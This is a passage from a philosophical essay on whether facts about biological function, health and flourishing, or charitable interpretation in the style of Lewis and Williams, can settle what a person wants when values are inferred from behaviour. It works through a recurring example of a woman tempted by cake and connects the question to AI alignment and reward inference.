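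leaving out any discount for delay. Here r is the reward she has just received, and V is her estimate of the reward still to come. At first the taste produces a large signal through r. After many desserts she expects the taste, so it produces little, and the sight of the cake produces the signal instead by raising V. An observer who looked only for what sets off the signal would conclude that Ana wants to see cake. If desires are what supply r, as Schroeder's theory seems to require, the better answer is the sweet taste, or possibly the energy if her body also signals that directly.

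Neither Ana nor her ancestors had encountered this particular cake before tonight. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists new desires among the special challenges for teleological theories. Papineau can appeal to learning, since years of enjoyable desserts may have selected a desire for cake in general. On Millikan's theory, a mechanism can pass on a function to something new that it produces. A chameleon's skin pattern may be new, but it still has the function of matching the branch, because the mechanism that made it has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal sits on. In the same way, a mechanism for forming desires could give Ana a desire for the cake in front of her. The theory then has to specify which features of the cake the desire is about, but a mechanism that forms desires for food could work with any of them.

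The answer would change what her friend should bring:

| Dessert | If she wants sweetness | If she wants energy | If she wants this kind of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual cake | Suits her | Suits her | Suits her |
| The same cake with a calorie-free sweetener | Suits her | Much less | Perhaps |
| A very ripe mango | Suits her | Somewhat | Does not |
| Bread with plenty of butter | Does not | Suits her | Does not |

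Suppose the friend secretly brings the version with the sweetener, and Ana eats it happily. Her behaviour is consistent with either desire. If she wants sweetness, she got what she wanted and made no mistake. If she wants energy, the sweetener fooled her, as the pellet fooled the frog.

The friend could then tell Ana about the sweetener. If Ana keeps choosing the cake, Papineau's argument about chocolate suggests that she wanted the sweetness, because a person who only wanted energy would lose interest. A follower of Millikan could reply that the craving belongs to an older system that can't use what Ana now knows, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. To choose between these answers, the friend has to decide whether she is asking what Ana wants or what Ana's craving is for, and teleosemantics was designed to answer the second question.

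## The view that health and flourishing supply the standard

Ana's friend might ask whether all this cake is good for Ana, rather than what the craving is for. Some Aristotelian philosophers think every living thing has a standard of this kind. An oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, and a wolf that shares the pack's food but never joins the hunt is a poor wolf. If the same is true of people, a desire that stops someone from living well as a human being is a defect. An observer could then assign that desire to the planner p, along with Ana's other failings, and include only the desires that serve her in the reward function R.

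### From the species to the individual

Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson developed the modern version of this view, mostly between 1995 and 2008. Their basic argument goes from a species to one of its members:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf leaves the hunting to the others.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Thompson is mainly interested in the first line. He compares it with "the bobcat breeds in spring", which is true although some bobcats never breed, and would still be true after a disastrous year in which most of them failed to. So it doesn't mean that all or even most bobcats breed in spring. Such statements also combine differently from statistics. If the bobcat has one feature and the bobcat has another, then the bobcat has both, whereas if 60 per cent of bobcats have each feature, as few as 20 per cent may have both. Thompson concludes that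 these statements describe a form of life, and an individual can fall short of it even when most of its fellows do too.

On this view, "good" always means good as a member of some kind. Peter Geach, an earlier defender, compared "good" with "small", since a small elephant is still a large animal. He also said that people need virtues as bees need stings, even though a bee may die when it stings. This makes it risky to infer an individual's interests from the standard for its species, because a bee that never stung would be defective but would live longer.

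Hursthouse assesses a social animal's desires and emotions, along with its parts, bodily operations and actions, by how well they serve the animal's survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. This suggests an argument that Ana's appetite is defective, because human beings eat in ways that keep them healthy and her appetite makes her eat in a way that harms her health. But enjoyment and the good functioning of the group are also on Hursthouse's list, and an evening cake with friends may serve both. To reach a verdict, an observer has to weigh health against pleasure and company, and the list doesn't include weights for them.

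### An objective target for AI

*Alignment to What?*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends a standard of this kind for AI alignment. Its author works in the natural-law tradition of Thomas Aquinas, which holds that what is good for a thing follows from what kind of thing it is, and that people can discover this by reasoning. The author makes three charges against using human preferences as the target:

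- Preferences are unstable. They shift with mood, wording and incentives, and a system that infers a reward function from such behaviour recovers something equally unstable.
- They are insufficient. People sometimes want things that harm them or that they later reject, so giving them what they want need not benefit them.
- They are circular as a foundation. Some researchers would have AI systems follow what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known proposal. But someone has to say which changes count as improvements. If preferences decide that, the account explains preferences by preferences. If something else decides it, preferences were not the foundation.

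The author criticizes all current approaches for taking their standard from somebody's choice, so that whoever controls the choice can change the standard. By contrast, a triangle ought to have three sides because of what a triangle is, and a heart ought to circulate blood for the same reason. The author argues that we can likewise learn what is good for human beings from biology, psychology and sociology.

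Only the charge of circularity bears much on how to infer values. If preferences are unstable, ΔR may vary from one evening to the next, but Ana can still have a preference tonight. The charge of insufficiency assumes that we can distinguish what people want from what is good for them, which an observer of Ana can't do. The charge of circularity is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a rule for correcting behaviour has to come from outside behaviour. But it also applies to flourishing, because weighing Ana's health against her evenings with friends requires a further standard, and taking that standard from people's preferences would be circular again.

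One commenter objected that biological parts rarely have a single function. Bones hold up the body, make blood cells and store calcium, and eating serves social bonds as well as nutrition. The author accepted this and replied that the argument requires only that some norms exist in nature that nobody chose. That is a fair defence of the existence of such norms, but it doesn't help the friend decide whether dessert is for nourishment or for company. The author also denies that research on flourishing would produce a specification for an AI to follow, partly because people dispute how to rank human goods, and thinks an AI should instead understand what is good for people and act on that understanding. But without a ranking there is no ΔR to infer. The author leaves the hardest step, from defective hearts to the choices of rational agents, to a promised second part.

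### Evidence of what she wants, or a replacement for it

The friend could use facts about flourishing as evidence of what Ana wants, since most people want to be well and Ana probably does too. Or she could use them in place of Ana's wants, and bring whatever is good for Ana whether or not Ana wants it. Only the first use addresses the problem of inferring values. The second rules out no compatible pairs, because the friend no longer needs to know which pair is right.

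Flourishing is good evidence against the most extreme hypotheses. If Ana's reward function were the exact reverse of an ordinary one, she would want to be ill, lonely and hungry, and hardly anyone wants those things for their own sake. Flourishing is weaker evidence about which dessert she prefers. In one row of Ana's table with β = 1, she prefers cake by 2.20 and feels no pull. In another, she prefers fruit by 0.80 and feels a pull of 3 towards cake. She takes cake 9 times in 10 under both, so by Bayes' rule, watching her choose doesn't change the friend's odds between them. If 7 in 10 people whose health suffers from nightly cake would rather have fruit, the friend should be 70 per cent confident that Ana would too.

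Even that may not justify bringing fruit. If the two preferences are on the same scale, fruit is better for Ana by 0.80 if the friend is right and worse by 2.20 if she is wrong. On average, it is slightly worse:

0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 2.20 = −0.10.

The friend would have to be more than 73 per cent confident before she switched.

She also needs a source for the figure of 7 in 10, and facts about health alone would not be enough. The behaviour of those other people is as ambiguous as Ana's, so nobody can count how many of them prefer fruit without making a normative assumption, such as that people report their preferences accurately in surveys.

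Existing measures of flourishing already rely on what people want. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) assesses how well AI systems support flourishing in seven dimensions, including health, close relationships and meaning. Most of these come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his core dimensions because nearly everyone desires them and people value them for their own sake. They should therefore be a reasonable guide to what Ana wants, but they fail the independence test. The list also depends on who draws it up. VanderWeele treats religious community as a path to flourishing, whereas Hilliard and colleagues made faith and spirituality a separate dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

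"Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing" tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions, and the best scored 72 out of 100. The test uses flourishing as a replacement for what the person asking wants, since a model gets credit for answers that would help people flourish whether or not that person wants them. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low result in any one dimension pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose someone scored Ana's evenings in the same way, giving cake 80 for happiness and 45 for health, and fruit 61 for both. Cake scores higher on an ordinary average, by 62.5 to 61, but fruit scores higher on the geometric mean, where cake gets √(80 × 45) = 60 and fruit still gets 61. The choice of average changes which option comes out ahead, even though Ana's happiness and health are the same in both calculations.

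In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also propose flourishing as a technical target, but they want users to decide what it consists of. They warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life could become paternalistic, and they contrast guidance a user has agreed to with goals others set for her. If Ana had asked an assistant to help her eat less cake, it could reasonably treat her cravings as obstacles. But the standard would then come from her own higher-order goals, and watching her eat would not be enough to show whether she had any.

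### Health as normal functioning

Health is the part of flourishing for which philosophers have worked out a standard in most detail. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argues that to be healthy is to function normally, and that biologists can establish what is normal without deciding what is desirable. His definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, which in practice means members of one species of the same sex and age group.
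2. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, in that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
3. An individual is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that lowers some part's efficiency below the typical level.

He adds a separate clause for injuries the environment causes in nearly everyone, because tooth decay is a disease even if almost everyone has it.

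This definition explains some otherwise puzzling medical classifications, none of which follows what people want. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but the inability to regrow a lost arm is not, because human arms typically don't grow back. Being short may harm someone's life more than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox remains a disease even when it protects someone from smallpox.

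Boorse's account therefore plausibly passes the independence test, but he doesn't claim that it passes the authority test. He holds that calling a condition a disease neither implies nor follows from the claim that someone should treat it. An observer who wants to count Ana's unhealthy desires as errors has to add that rule herself. Boorse also acknowledges that biology leaves two choices open. Convention determines how far below average a part's functioning must fall before the part is diseased, and the goals that define functions depend partly on a biologist's interests. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because those are the goals he finds in physiology textbooks.

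The choice of reference class can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bone density averages 1.00 gram per square centimetre in women in their twenties and 0.78 in women aged 75, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. A 75-year-old woman has a reading of 0.72.

| Reference class | Standard deviations from the average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Women in their twenties | (0.72 − 1.00) / 0.10 = −2.8 | Osteoporosis |
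| Women of 75 | (0.72 − 0.78) / 0.10 = −0.6 | Normal for her age |

Doctors use both comparisons. Comparison with young adults gives a T-score, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has defined osteoporosis since 1994 as a T-score of −2.5 or lower. Comparison with people of the same age gives a Z-score, and *Emphatic information on bone mineral loss using quantitative ultrasound sonometer* puts the warning level at −2. Under Boorse's definition, the woman's reference class is women of her own age, so her bones count as healthy.

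### Who belongs in the comparison?

In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) argues that no biological fact determines which reference class is the right one. If we compare heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, their damaged livers count as normal and therefore healthy. Boorse can't reject that class on the ground that many of its members are ill, because he needs reference classes to define illness.

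Boorse says that the right classes are natural, uniform and share a design. Kingma replies that classes of ill people can have these features too. Diseases occur in nature, and frequency can't decide which classes are natural, because queen bees are rare and short-sightedness is common. People with Down's syndrome resemble one another in recognisable ways that have a genetic basis, as men do. Boorse might say that a design is whatever natural selection has maintained, but selection has also maintained sickle-cell anaemia.

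Another possible rule would exclude any class whose defining trait lowers its members' chances of survival. This would exclude men, who die younger than women in nearly every society. If the rule required a larger drop in survival, it would include the class of people with colds.

Kingma's most important example for the study of values is homosexuality. Boorse's theory counts it as a disease because it interferes with typical reproduction, although he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. Kingma imagines a rival theory that differs only in dividing people by sexual orientation as well as by age and sex, and that therefore counts homosexuality as normal. Because the two theories agree on every fact about reproduction, she concludes that choosing between them requires a value judgement. An observer who adopted Boorse's classes and assigned every dysfunction to the planner would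 have to treat a gay man's attraction to men as a mistake in his pursuit of what he really wants. This is a strong reason not to infer error from dysfunction, even for someone who accepts Boorse's definition of disease.

Boorse replied in 2014 with an analogy, which Werkhoven examines in *Health and Reference Classes* (2020). Someone could define a mare as an adult female mammal, which would make a sow a mare. We can reject that definition without relying on values, because it isn't what the word means. Similarly, Boorse says, medicine already has a concept of disease, and he is only describing it. Werkhoven thinks this reply is too weak, because a critic can answer that the medical concept reflects doctors' values. He defends Boorse in three other ways. First, he argues that prior judgements about who is ill can support a definition without being part of it, just as clear cases of cause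 and effect can support a theory of causation. Second, people can welcome a disease, as they might welcome cowpox during a smallpox epidemic, without making it any less a disease. Third, he argues that we can justify choosing one theory of health over a rival without relying on values.

Boorse also claimed that alternative reference classes exist only in philosophers' minds. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, finds them in ordinary medical practice. Doctors compare older women with young ones because they want to predict fractures. Since 2007 the WHO has used young women as the reference class for older men too, because men and women with the same bone density have about the same risk of fracture. In the invented example, suppose young men average 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.11. An older man with a reading of 0.80 scores about −2.5 against young men and −2.0 against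 young women, so he has osteoporosis only when compared with young men.

Boorse knew that osteoporosis was a difficult case. He suggested that old age might not be a proper stage of human life, which would make young adults the natural comparison for everyone older. But he recognised that this would also make the menopause a disease.

The doctors' choice seems sensible, since their patients don't want broken hips. It is harder to choose a class this way for Ana, because the observer is trying to find out what she wants. If the observer chooses a class to suit what people like Ana want, the standard fails the independence test. If the observer copies Boorse's classes from medical textbooks, she still has no reason to think that departures from them are mistakes by Ana's own standards.

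### Dysfunction plus harm

Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of mental disorder, explicitly includes a value judgement in his definition. In 1992 he proposed that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person. Scientists establish the failure, but the standards of the person's society determine whether it is harmful. Ordinary grief hurts, but it is not a disorder because no mechanism has failed. A failure that does no harm is not a disorder either.

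This gives us a reason to care about disorders, something Boorse's account deliberately leaves out, but it doesn't solve the observer's problem. Ana's neighbours may think that nightly cake is harmful, but their opinion is weak evidence of what she values. The observer could instead judge harm by Ana's own standards, but would already have to know what they are.

### Selection, welfare and forms of life

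Wakefield defines dysfunction in terms of natural selection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, William FitzPatrick argues that this kind of function is the wrong basis for a standard of flourishing. He accepts that hearts have functions, and that human emotions probably do too. But he thinks that functions depend on a history of selection, and a trait spreads when it gets the genes behind it copied more than the genes behind rival traits. This often benefits the organism, but when welfare and gene replication conflict, selection favours replication. For example, a taste for sugar that helped people have more children could spread even if it made their old age miserable. Ana's appetite could therefore be performing its evolved function while making her life worse.

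Foot had already distinguished her notion of function from the evolutionary one. She argued that to call a trait an adaptation is to say something about the history of a species, whereas its function in her sense is its place in the lives of the individuals that have it. Hursthouse likewise says that her evaluations are not about how well animals replicate their genes. FitzPatrick's objection doesn't refute the claim that wolves hunt in packs, or the claim that a wolf that won't hunt is defective.

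This reply makes it harder to tell which statements about a form of life are correct, because neo-Aristotelians don't accept either a species' history or statistics as decisive. The difficulty hardly matters for wolves, since naturalists mostly agree on how they live, but it matters a great deal for people. "Human beings eat sweet things when they can get them" and "human beings restrain their appetites for the sake of their health" both sound true of the species, yet Ana is a good specimen according to the first and a defective one according to the second.

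Neo-Aristotelians could return to selection to settle such questions, but they might not like the results. Some theorists think that people's readiness to punish cheats at their own expense spread because it helped groups displace their rivals. If that function set the standard, helping one's group displace its rivals would be part of being a good human. Moosavi (2019) defends Foot with an organisational account, on which functions serve the flourishing of the organism that has them. But, as FitzPatrick reports, her account leaves the details of human flourishing outside biology, and the friend would need those details to choose a dessert.

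### What Ana's health would tell her friend

Suppose a doctor finds that nightly cake is damaging Ana's health. On Boorse's account the damage may well be a disease, but it doesn't follow that her appetite is defective. If most women her age have a similar appetite, hers is statistically normal, and the harm comes from having it in a town full of bakeries. A neo-Aristotelian could still call the appetite a defect, because on that view the standard for a form of life isn't a statistical average. But the friend couldn't learn from this how large the pull b is, or which dessert Ana prefers.

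If the friend treats health as evidence, what Ana does with the doctor's news matters. Suppose that 6 in 10 of the people who would rather have fruit cut down on cake after such a warning, but only 1 in 10 of those who would rather have cake. Ana hears the warning and carries on as before. The friend started out 70 per cent confident that Ana would rather have fruit, and should now be only about 51 per cent confident:

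(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

That is well below the 73 per cent she needed, so she should keep bringing cake. If she were using health in place of Ana's wants, Ana's response would not affect which dessert she should bring, unless it changed what was good for Ana. She would bring fruit both before and after the warning, and would not need a view about which dessert Ana prefers.

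## The view that function does part of the work and charitable interpretation the rest

When Ana's friend decides what to bring, she assumes that Ana is fairly sensible and wants the sorts of things people usually want, and she looks for an account of Ana's evenings that fits. She probably does this without thinking about fitness or reference classes. Philosophers call this way of interpreting people charity, and some think it helps determine what a person wants, as well as helping others find out. On a mixed view, functional facts settle what Ana sees and what she is trying to do, and charity settles the beliefs and desires in between.

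### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's exposition of Lewis's theory, includes Karl's evolutionary ancestry among these facts, so the observer has any facts about function that depend on it. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires. He isn't proposing a method for real investigators, who could never know so much.

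His answer is that the correct beliefs and desires are those that best satisfy six constraints. Two of them do most of the work for wants:

- Rationalization requires beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. In formal terms, his action must have the highest expected utility of those open to him, or tie for the highest.
- Charity requires the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have.

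The other four principles concern Karl's language. One is that the sentences he can be brought to utter should normally express what he believes. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires, which would help us interpret Ana's sighs, but he couldn't see how to state it.

Lewis prefers a version of charity that makes allowance for Karl's life to a cruder one that would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allowed. On Lewis's version, the same way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's experience to roughly his. If every bowl of fruit Karl has seen was wax, for example, he can reasonably believe that this one is too. Likewise, the same basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing can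 change basic values, as when someone learns to like raw eel.

Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because we can't rule out from Karl's behaviour alone that his values and his planner are both reversed. Lewis takes charity from common sense. He thinks people share a rough theory of how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and that this theory defines the words "belief" and "desire". If so, charity does well on the authority test, because there is no further fact about what Karl wants that could make the best interpretation wrong.

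*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that, on one reading, any behaviour would confirm both principles, so they add nothing to the physical facts. The objection applies to the formal version of Rationalization, which every agent satisfies under some reward function, but it applies less to charity, because our own values don't change to suit whatever Karl does.

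Lewis later decided that he had paid too much attention to Karl as an individual. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) compares Karl to a pocket calculator. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. If a faulty calculator of that model is in the same state, we would still say that it has that number in the register, even if the state has the wrong effects. In the same way, we should interpret Karl's inner states by whichever scheme works best for his kind.

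Suppose the sight of cake puts most people into a state that leads them to plan, pay and cross town for it. If Ana's kind is people in general, that state would be a desire in her too, even if all it does in her is move her hand. But if her kind is people who have had cake every night for years, the same state might be a habit. This is the reference class problem again. Lewis accepts that nothing may settle which kind is the right one, and that Karl's desires may then be partly indeterminate.

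### Williams's two layers

The philosopher Robert Williams uses function to explain what some of an agent's states represent. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), which summarizes his 2020 book of the same title, starts with a thermostat. A metal strip inside it bends as the room warms, and the thermostat works properly only if particular temperatures produce particular bends, so each bend represents a temperature. Williams accepts teleosemantics for states about this simple. He holds that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being produced by, and he gives a parallel account of the intentions that guide movement.

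He doesn't extend this account to beliefs and desires, because they can fail when nothing has malfunctioned. Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and it falls down. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it. (A defender of teleosemantics could reply that sperm rarely do what they are for either. Williams allows that others are betting on a more sophisticated functional theory, but he keeps to the simple one.)

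He adds a second layer for beliefs and desires. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, given her evidence and dispositions to act. The account therefore also needs facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action.

Facts about function limit which interpretations are charitable. On the interpretation discussed earlier, Ana wants fruit and takes the cake because she believes it is fruit. But if her visual state represents a slice of cake, and she intends to pick up that slice, the belief that it is fruit goes against her evidence, so this interpretation makes her less rational.

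But function leaves much undetermined. Perception and movement concern only a person's surroundings, which Williams pictures as a bubble. An interpreter could reassign the contents of all Ana's thoughts about things outside the bubble, such as her health in thirty years, and what she perceives and does inside it would make just as much sense. Williams uses the second layer to exclude such interpretations, on the ground that they make her a worse reasoner.

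David Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks this is more than is needed. If perception already represents things as one metre apart, a thinker can combine such distances to think about places 200 metres away, and her thoughts get their content from what she sees. Function, together with a few ordinary rules of inference, might then explain more than Williams uses it to explain. Williams answers in *Reply to Critics* (2021) that the function of a whole perceptual state doesn't determine what each of its parts represents. A relation that matches "one metre apart" everywhere Ana and her ancestors have been, but differs elsewhere, may fit the function equally well.

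The layers are also not fully separate. In the same reply, Williams favours an account on which a belief is justified only if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth. An exact copy of Sally that formed by chance would have no such system, and so no reason to believe what its eyes seemed to show. Any uncertainty about function therefore also affects the layer that was meant to resolve it.

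### The degenerate pairs again

Armstrong and Mindermann calculate how far an agent falls short of her own goals under each degenerate pair. Their results pose a difficulty for the view that charity means attributing few mistakes to people.

| Pair | Function of perception and intention | Shortfall at each step | Reasons for the wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Allows it | 0 | She wants nothing, so nothing she does has a point |
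| Greedy planner, reward for compliance | Allows it | 0 | She has no reason to want this |
| Anti-greedy planner, opposite reward | Allows it | 1 | She has no reason to want this either |

The first layer excludes none of the three pairs, since in each of them Ana can see cake and intend to take it. If the second layer only minimised the shortfall, it would exclude the anti-greedy pair but rank the other two above any realistic account of Ana, because a realistic account would include some mistakes. Lewis's formal version of Rationalization has the same gap, because all actions tie for the highest expected utility when every outcome is worth zero.

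Williams needs a richer idea of rationality than structural rationality, which is being consistent and taking suitable means to one's ends. He adds substantive rationality, which is responding to the reasons there are. A woman who cared only about doing whatever her policy prescribed would be perfectly rational in the structural sense, but she would be ignoring every reason she had to eat one thing rather than another. Interpreting Ana as wanting pleasure, health and company represents her as more responsive to reasons, though worse at getting what she wants.

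The indifferent pair may still be true of some creatures. One imagined creature has all Sally's experiences and behaviour, but its inner workings are a giant table that lists a response to every possible input. Williams thinks this creature would be "as dumb as a toaster" and wouldn't share Sally's beliefs and desires, because it lacks the inner states that an interpretation of Sally applies to. It seems about right to say that this creature wants nothing and just behaves. So whether the indifferent pair is true of Ana depends partly on how her brain is organised, which her policy doesn't reveal.

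Chalmers doubts that substantive rationality helps determine what people believe and want. He points out that we can easily imagine someone with no morals, and almost as easily someone who never learns from experience, but that it is much harder to imagine someone whose actions never serve her ends. This supports excluding the anti-greedy pair, but the woman who wants only to comply with her own policy is coherent, so an interpreter who followed Chalmers would need another way to exclude her. Chalmers would look at the inferences an agent actually makes, which might be enough, since a person whose brain never represents her policy can hardly want to comply with it.

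### Why people agree

People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people seem to share many normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong trace some of these assumptions to the human "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what others think and feel. Their example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem so trivial that programmers may build them into a system without noticing, by correcting "obvious" errors.

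A functional account could explain why people share the assumptions behind charitable interpretation. Our ancestors depended on one another for food and protection, and those who could anticipate their neighbours would have had an advantage. Selection may therefore have given nearly everyone the same capacity for inferring what others think and want, along with the same assumptions. If this conjecture is right, charitable interpretation might itself be an adaptation.

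It is less clear whether the explanation also justifies the assumptions, because selection for prediction can't show that they are true. One argument that it does justify them compares mindreading with eyesight. We trust our eyes partly because ancestors who misjudged cliffs left fewer descendants, and ancestors who misread their neighbours presumably did badly too. But misjudging a cliff can lead to a fall, whereas some ways of misreading neighbours would have done no harm. An ancestor who credited her neighbours with reversed wants and reversed planning would have predicted exactly the same behaviour, including their thanks and complaints, and would have done just as well by acting on those predictions.

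Selection may even have favoured shared mistakes. Suppose that failing to spot an enemy does 20 times as much harm as wrongly suspecting a friend. Suspecting someone then does less harm on average than trusting them whenever their chance of being hostile is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A population could inherit this suspicion and agree about who was hostile, while being wrong about most of the people it suspected.

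Lewis's theory supports a better argument for the other side. If the shared assumptions define what wanting is, they don't need to track some further fact. Evolution explains why humans have the concept of desire, and the concept sets the standard for applying it. This seems right for the broadest assumptions, such as that people don't generally want the opposite of everything they do. Someone who denied that would hardly be talking about wants. But two people who understand the word "want" can disagree about whether a woman who sighs after eating cake would rather have had fruit, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

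### Whose idea of reasonable?

The main objection to charity is that it brings in the interpreter's own idea of what is reasonable. A friend who thinks sensible people look after their health will attribute different values to Ana than a friend who thinks sensible people enjoy themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that when someone splits a policy into a planner and a reward function, the result also reveals something about that person's culture and personality, and even about how the question was put. Letting Ana interpret herself wouldn't avoid this, because people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

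Lewis anticipated the complaint that claims about what Karl ought to desire are only our opinion. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he asked. This is a good answer for anyone who has to interpret Karl today, but it doesn't show that interpreters with different opinions would reach the same interpretation.

Williams has a more ambitious reply, that the correct interpretation depends on what the agent really has reason to believe and do, not on any interpreter's opinion. If Ana's two friends disagree about her, at least one of them is wrong about reasons. The reply works as an account of what makes an interpretation correct, provided that there are facts about reasons. Chalmers doubts that Williams can explain these facts in purely natural terms, and calls that a huge task in itself. Williams accepts that interpreting an alien would require an account of alien rationality,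 or of rationality in general, and that neither is readily available.

But even if all the normative facts exist, Ana's friend can know them only through her own judgement. Williams has removed the interpreter from the definition of a desire, but finding out what someone desires still requires one. Charity passes the independence test in that the friend can apply it without already knowing Ana's values, but she has to rely on her own values to do so.

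### Tempted or content

On the mixed view, we use facts about function to establish that Ana sees cake and intends to take it, and then use charitable interpretation to determine whether she is tempted or content. If charity required us to interpret her as perfectly rational, it would rule out temptation from the start, but Elliott stresses that Lewis never meant this. On Lewis's understanding of common sense, people are close enough to rational but still have failings.

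Suppose that Ana has heard the doctor's warning and believes it. As before, cake is worth 2.20 more to her than fruit on taste alone, and someone with ordinary values would subtract 3 for the harm to her health. If Ana has ordinary values, she prefers fruit by 0.80 but is tempted by cake. She takes cake on 9 evenings in 10 and loses 0.80 by her own standards each time, an average of 0.72 an evening. If instead her health counts for nothing with her, her values are strange but she is content. She then prefers cake by 2.20 (ΔR = 2.20) and goes wrong only on the 1 evening in 10 when she takes fruit, losing an average of 0.22 an evening.

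The first interpretation does better on Charity and the second on Rationalization, and Lewis doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. An interpreter who cared only about avoiding attributing mistakes to Ana would choose neither and set the value of her health at exactly 2.20, so that Ana had no preference and nothing she did could be an error. Lewis thought that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. If Ana resembles the thief, there is no fact about whether she is tempted or content, so her friend isn't missing anything. Williams could insist that the facts about rationality determine how much each failing counts, but he would still have to explain how the friend could find out.

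The evenings when the cake was in the drawer, and Ana mostly left it there, give a charitable interpreter more evidence. A friend who thinks a sensible person's liking for cake doesn't depend on whether she can see it will conclude that Ana is tempted. But another friend might think it sensible to enjoy a cake set out on the table and not want one she has to dig out of a drawer. That friend would see Ana as content on both kinds of evening.

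## The view that functional facts only move the underdetermination

Ana's two friends have the same facts about her and disagree only because they have different ideas of what a sensible person can enjoy. A sceptic would expect this, because they think we can never infer what an agent wants from a fact about function without an assumption about how function bears on wanting. They also think we are as free to choose that assumption as we were to choose the planner and the reward function.

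### A theorem about bridges

The sceptic can state this objection in the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. Let E be all the functional facts about an agent, including what her parts evolved to do, what they contribute now and what she needs in order to live well. A bridge assumption B takes her policy π and E and returns a compatible pair. Then for any π, any E and any reward function R, some bridge assumption returns a pair that contains R.

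The proof uses Theorem 1, by which some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Let B be the rule that returns (p, R) whatever E contains.

This result is modelled on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though they don't state it themselves, and it is just as trivial. But it shows that a longer list of facts won't help by itself. If somebody adds a brain scan, or a fact that is supposed to show which bridge is correct, the addition becomes part of E and the same proof applies.

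A bridge that ignores the facts is silly, of course, but sensible bridges disagree too. Take the earlier case, with β = 1, in which biologists found that Ana's taste for sugar adds 3 to her log-odds of taking cake and everything else subtracts 0.80. Let k be the share of the taste that a bridge counts as something she values, with the rest counting as a pull. Then

ΔR = 3k − 0.80.

The two earlier verdicts correspond to k = 1, where she prefers cake, and k = 0, where she prefers fruit. Her preference switches at about k = 0.27. The biologists supplied the 3 and the 0.80, but no measurement of that kind supplies k.

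In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor considers an argument from the effects of a frog's behaviour on its fitness to what the behaviour is for, and from there to what the frog believes and wants. He objects that nothing about purpose or content seems to follow directly from the assumption that catching flies is an adaptation. Ana's friend must also infer what Ana prefers from what her craving is about.

### "Is" and "ought"

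Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They treat the agent's behaviour as what is and her reward function as what ought to be, and say that nobody can infer the second from the first without extra assumptions. They add that an observer can't calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function without first assigning a probability to each planner, because the calculation averages over planners.

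Functional facts fit into the same framework. Suppose that two pairs, (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂), both produce Ana's policy. When the friend learns E, she should multiply her odds between them by

P(E | p₁, R₁) / P(E | p₂, R₂).

The policy doesn't affect her odds because both pairs predict it perfectly. So E changes her odds only if these functional facts are more likely under one pair than the other, and claiming that they are means adopting a bridge. She might think, for example, that a strong evolved response to sugar is twice as common among people who prefer cake as among people who are merely tempted by it. But counting the people in each group would require a normative assumption, as the figure of 7 in 10 did.

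The comparison with Hume isn't exact. His gap is between any description of the world and any claim about what ought to be. Whether Ana prefers fruit looks like an ordinary fact about her, unlike whether her friend ought to bring it. If wanting is a natural state, as teleosemantics holds, the right functional facts might settle what she wants without closing Hume's gap.

The sceptic can raise two regresses that are easy to confuse. In the descriptive one, the sceptic asks which effect of a trait, at which level and over which period, fixes its function. In the normative one, the sceptic asks why that function should be the standard for judging Ana.

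### Can the facts of selection end the descriptive regress?

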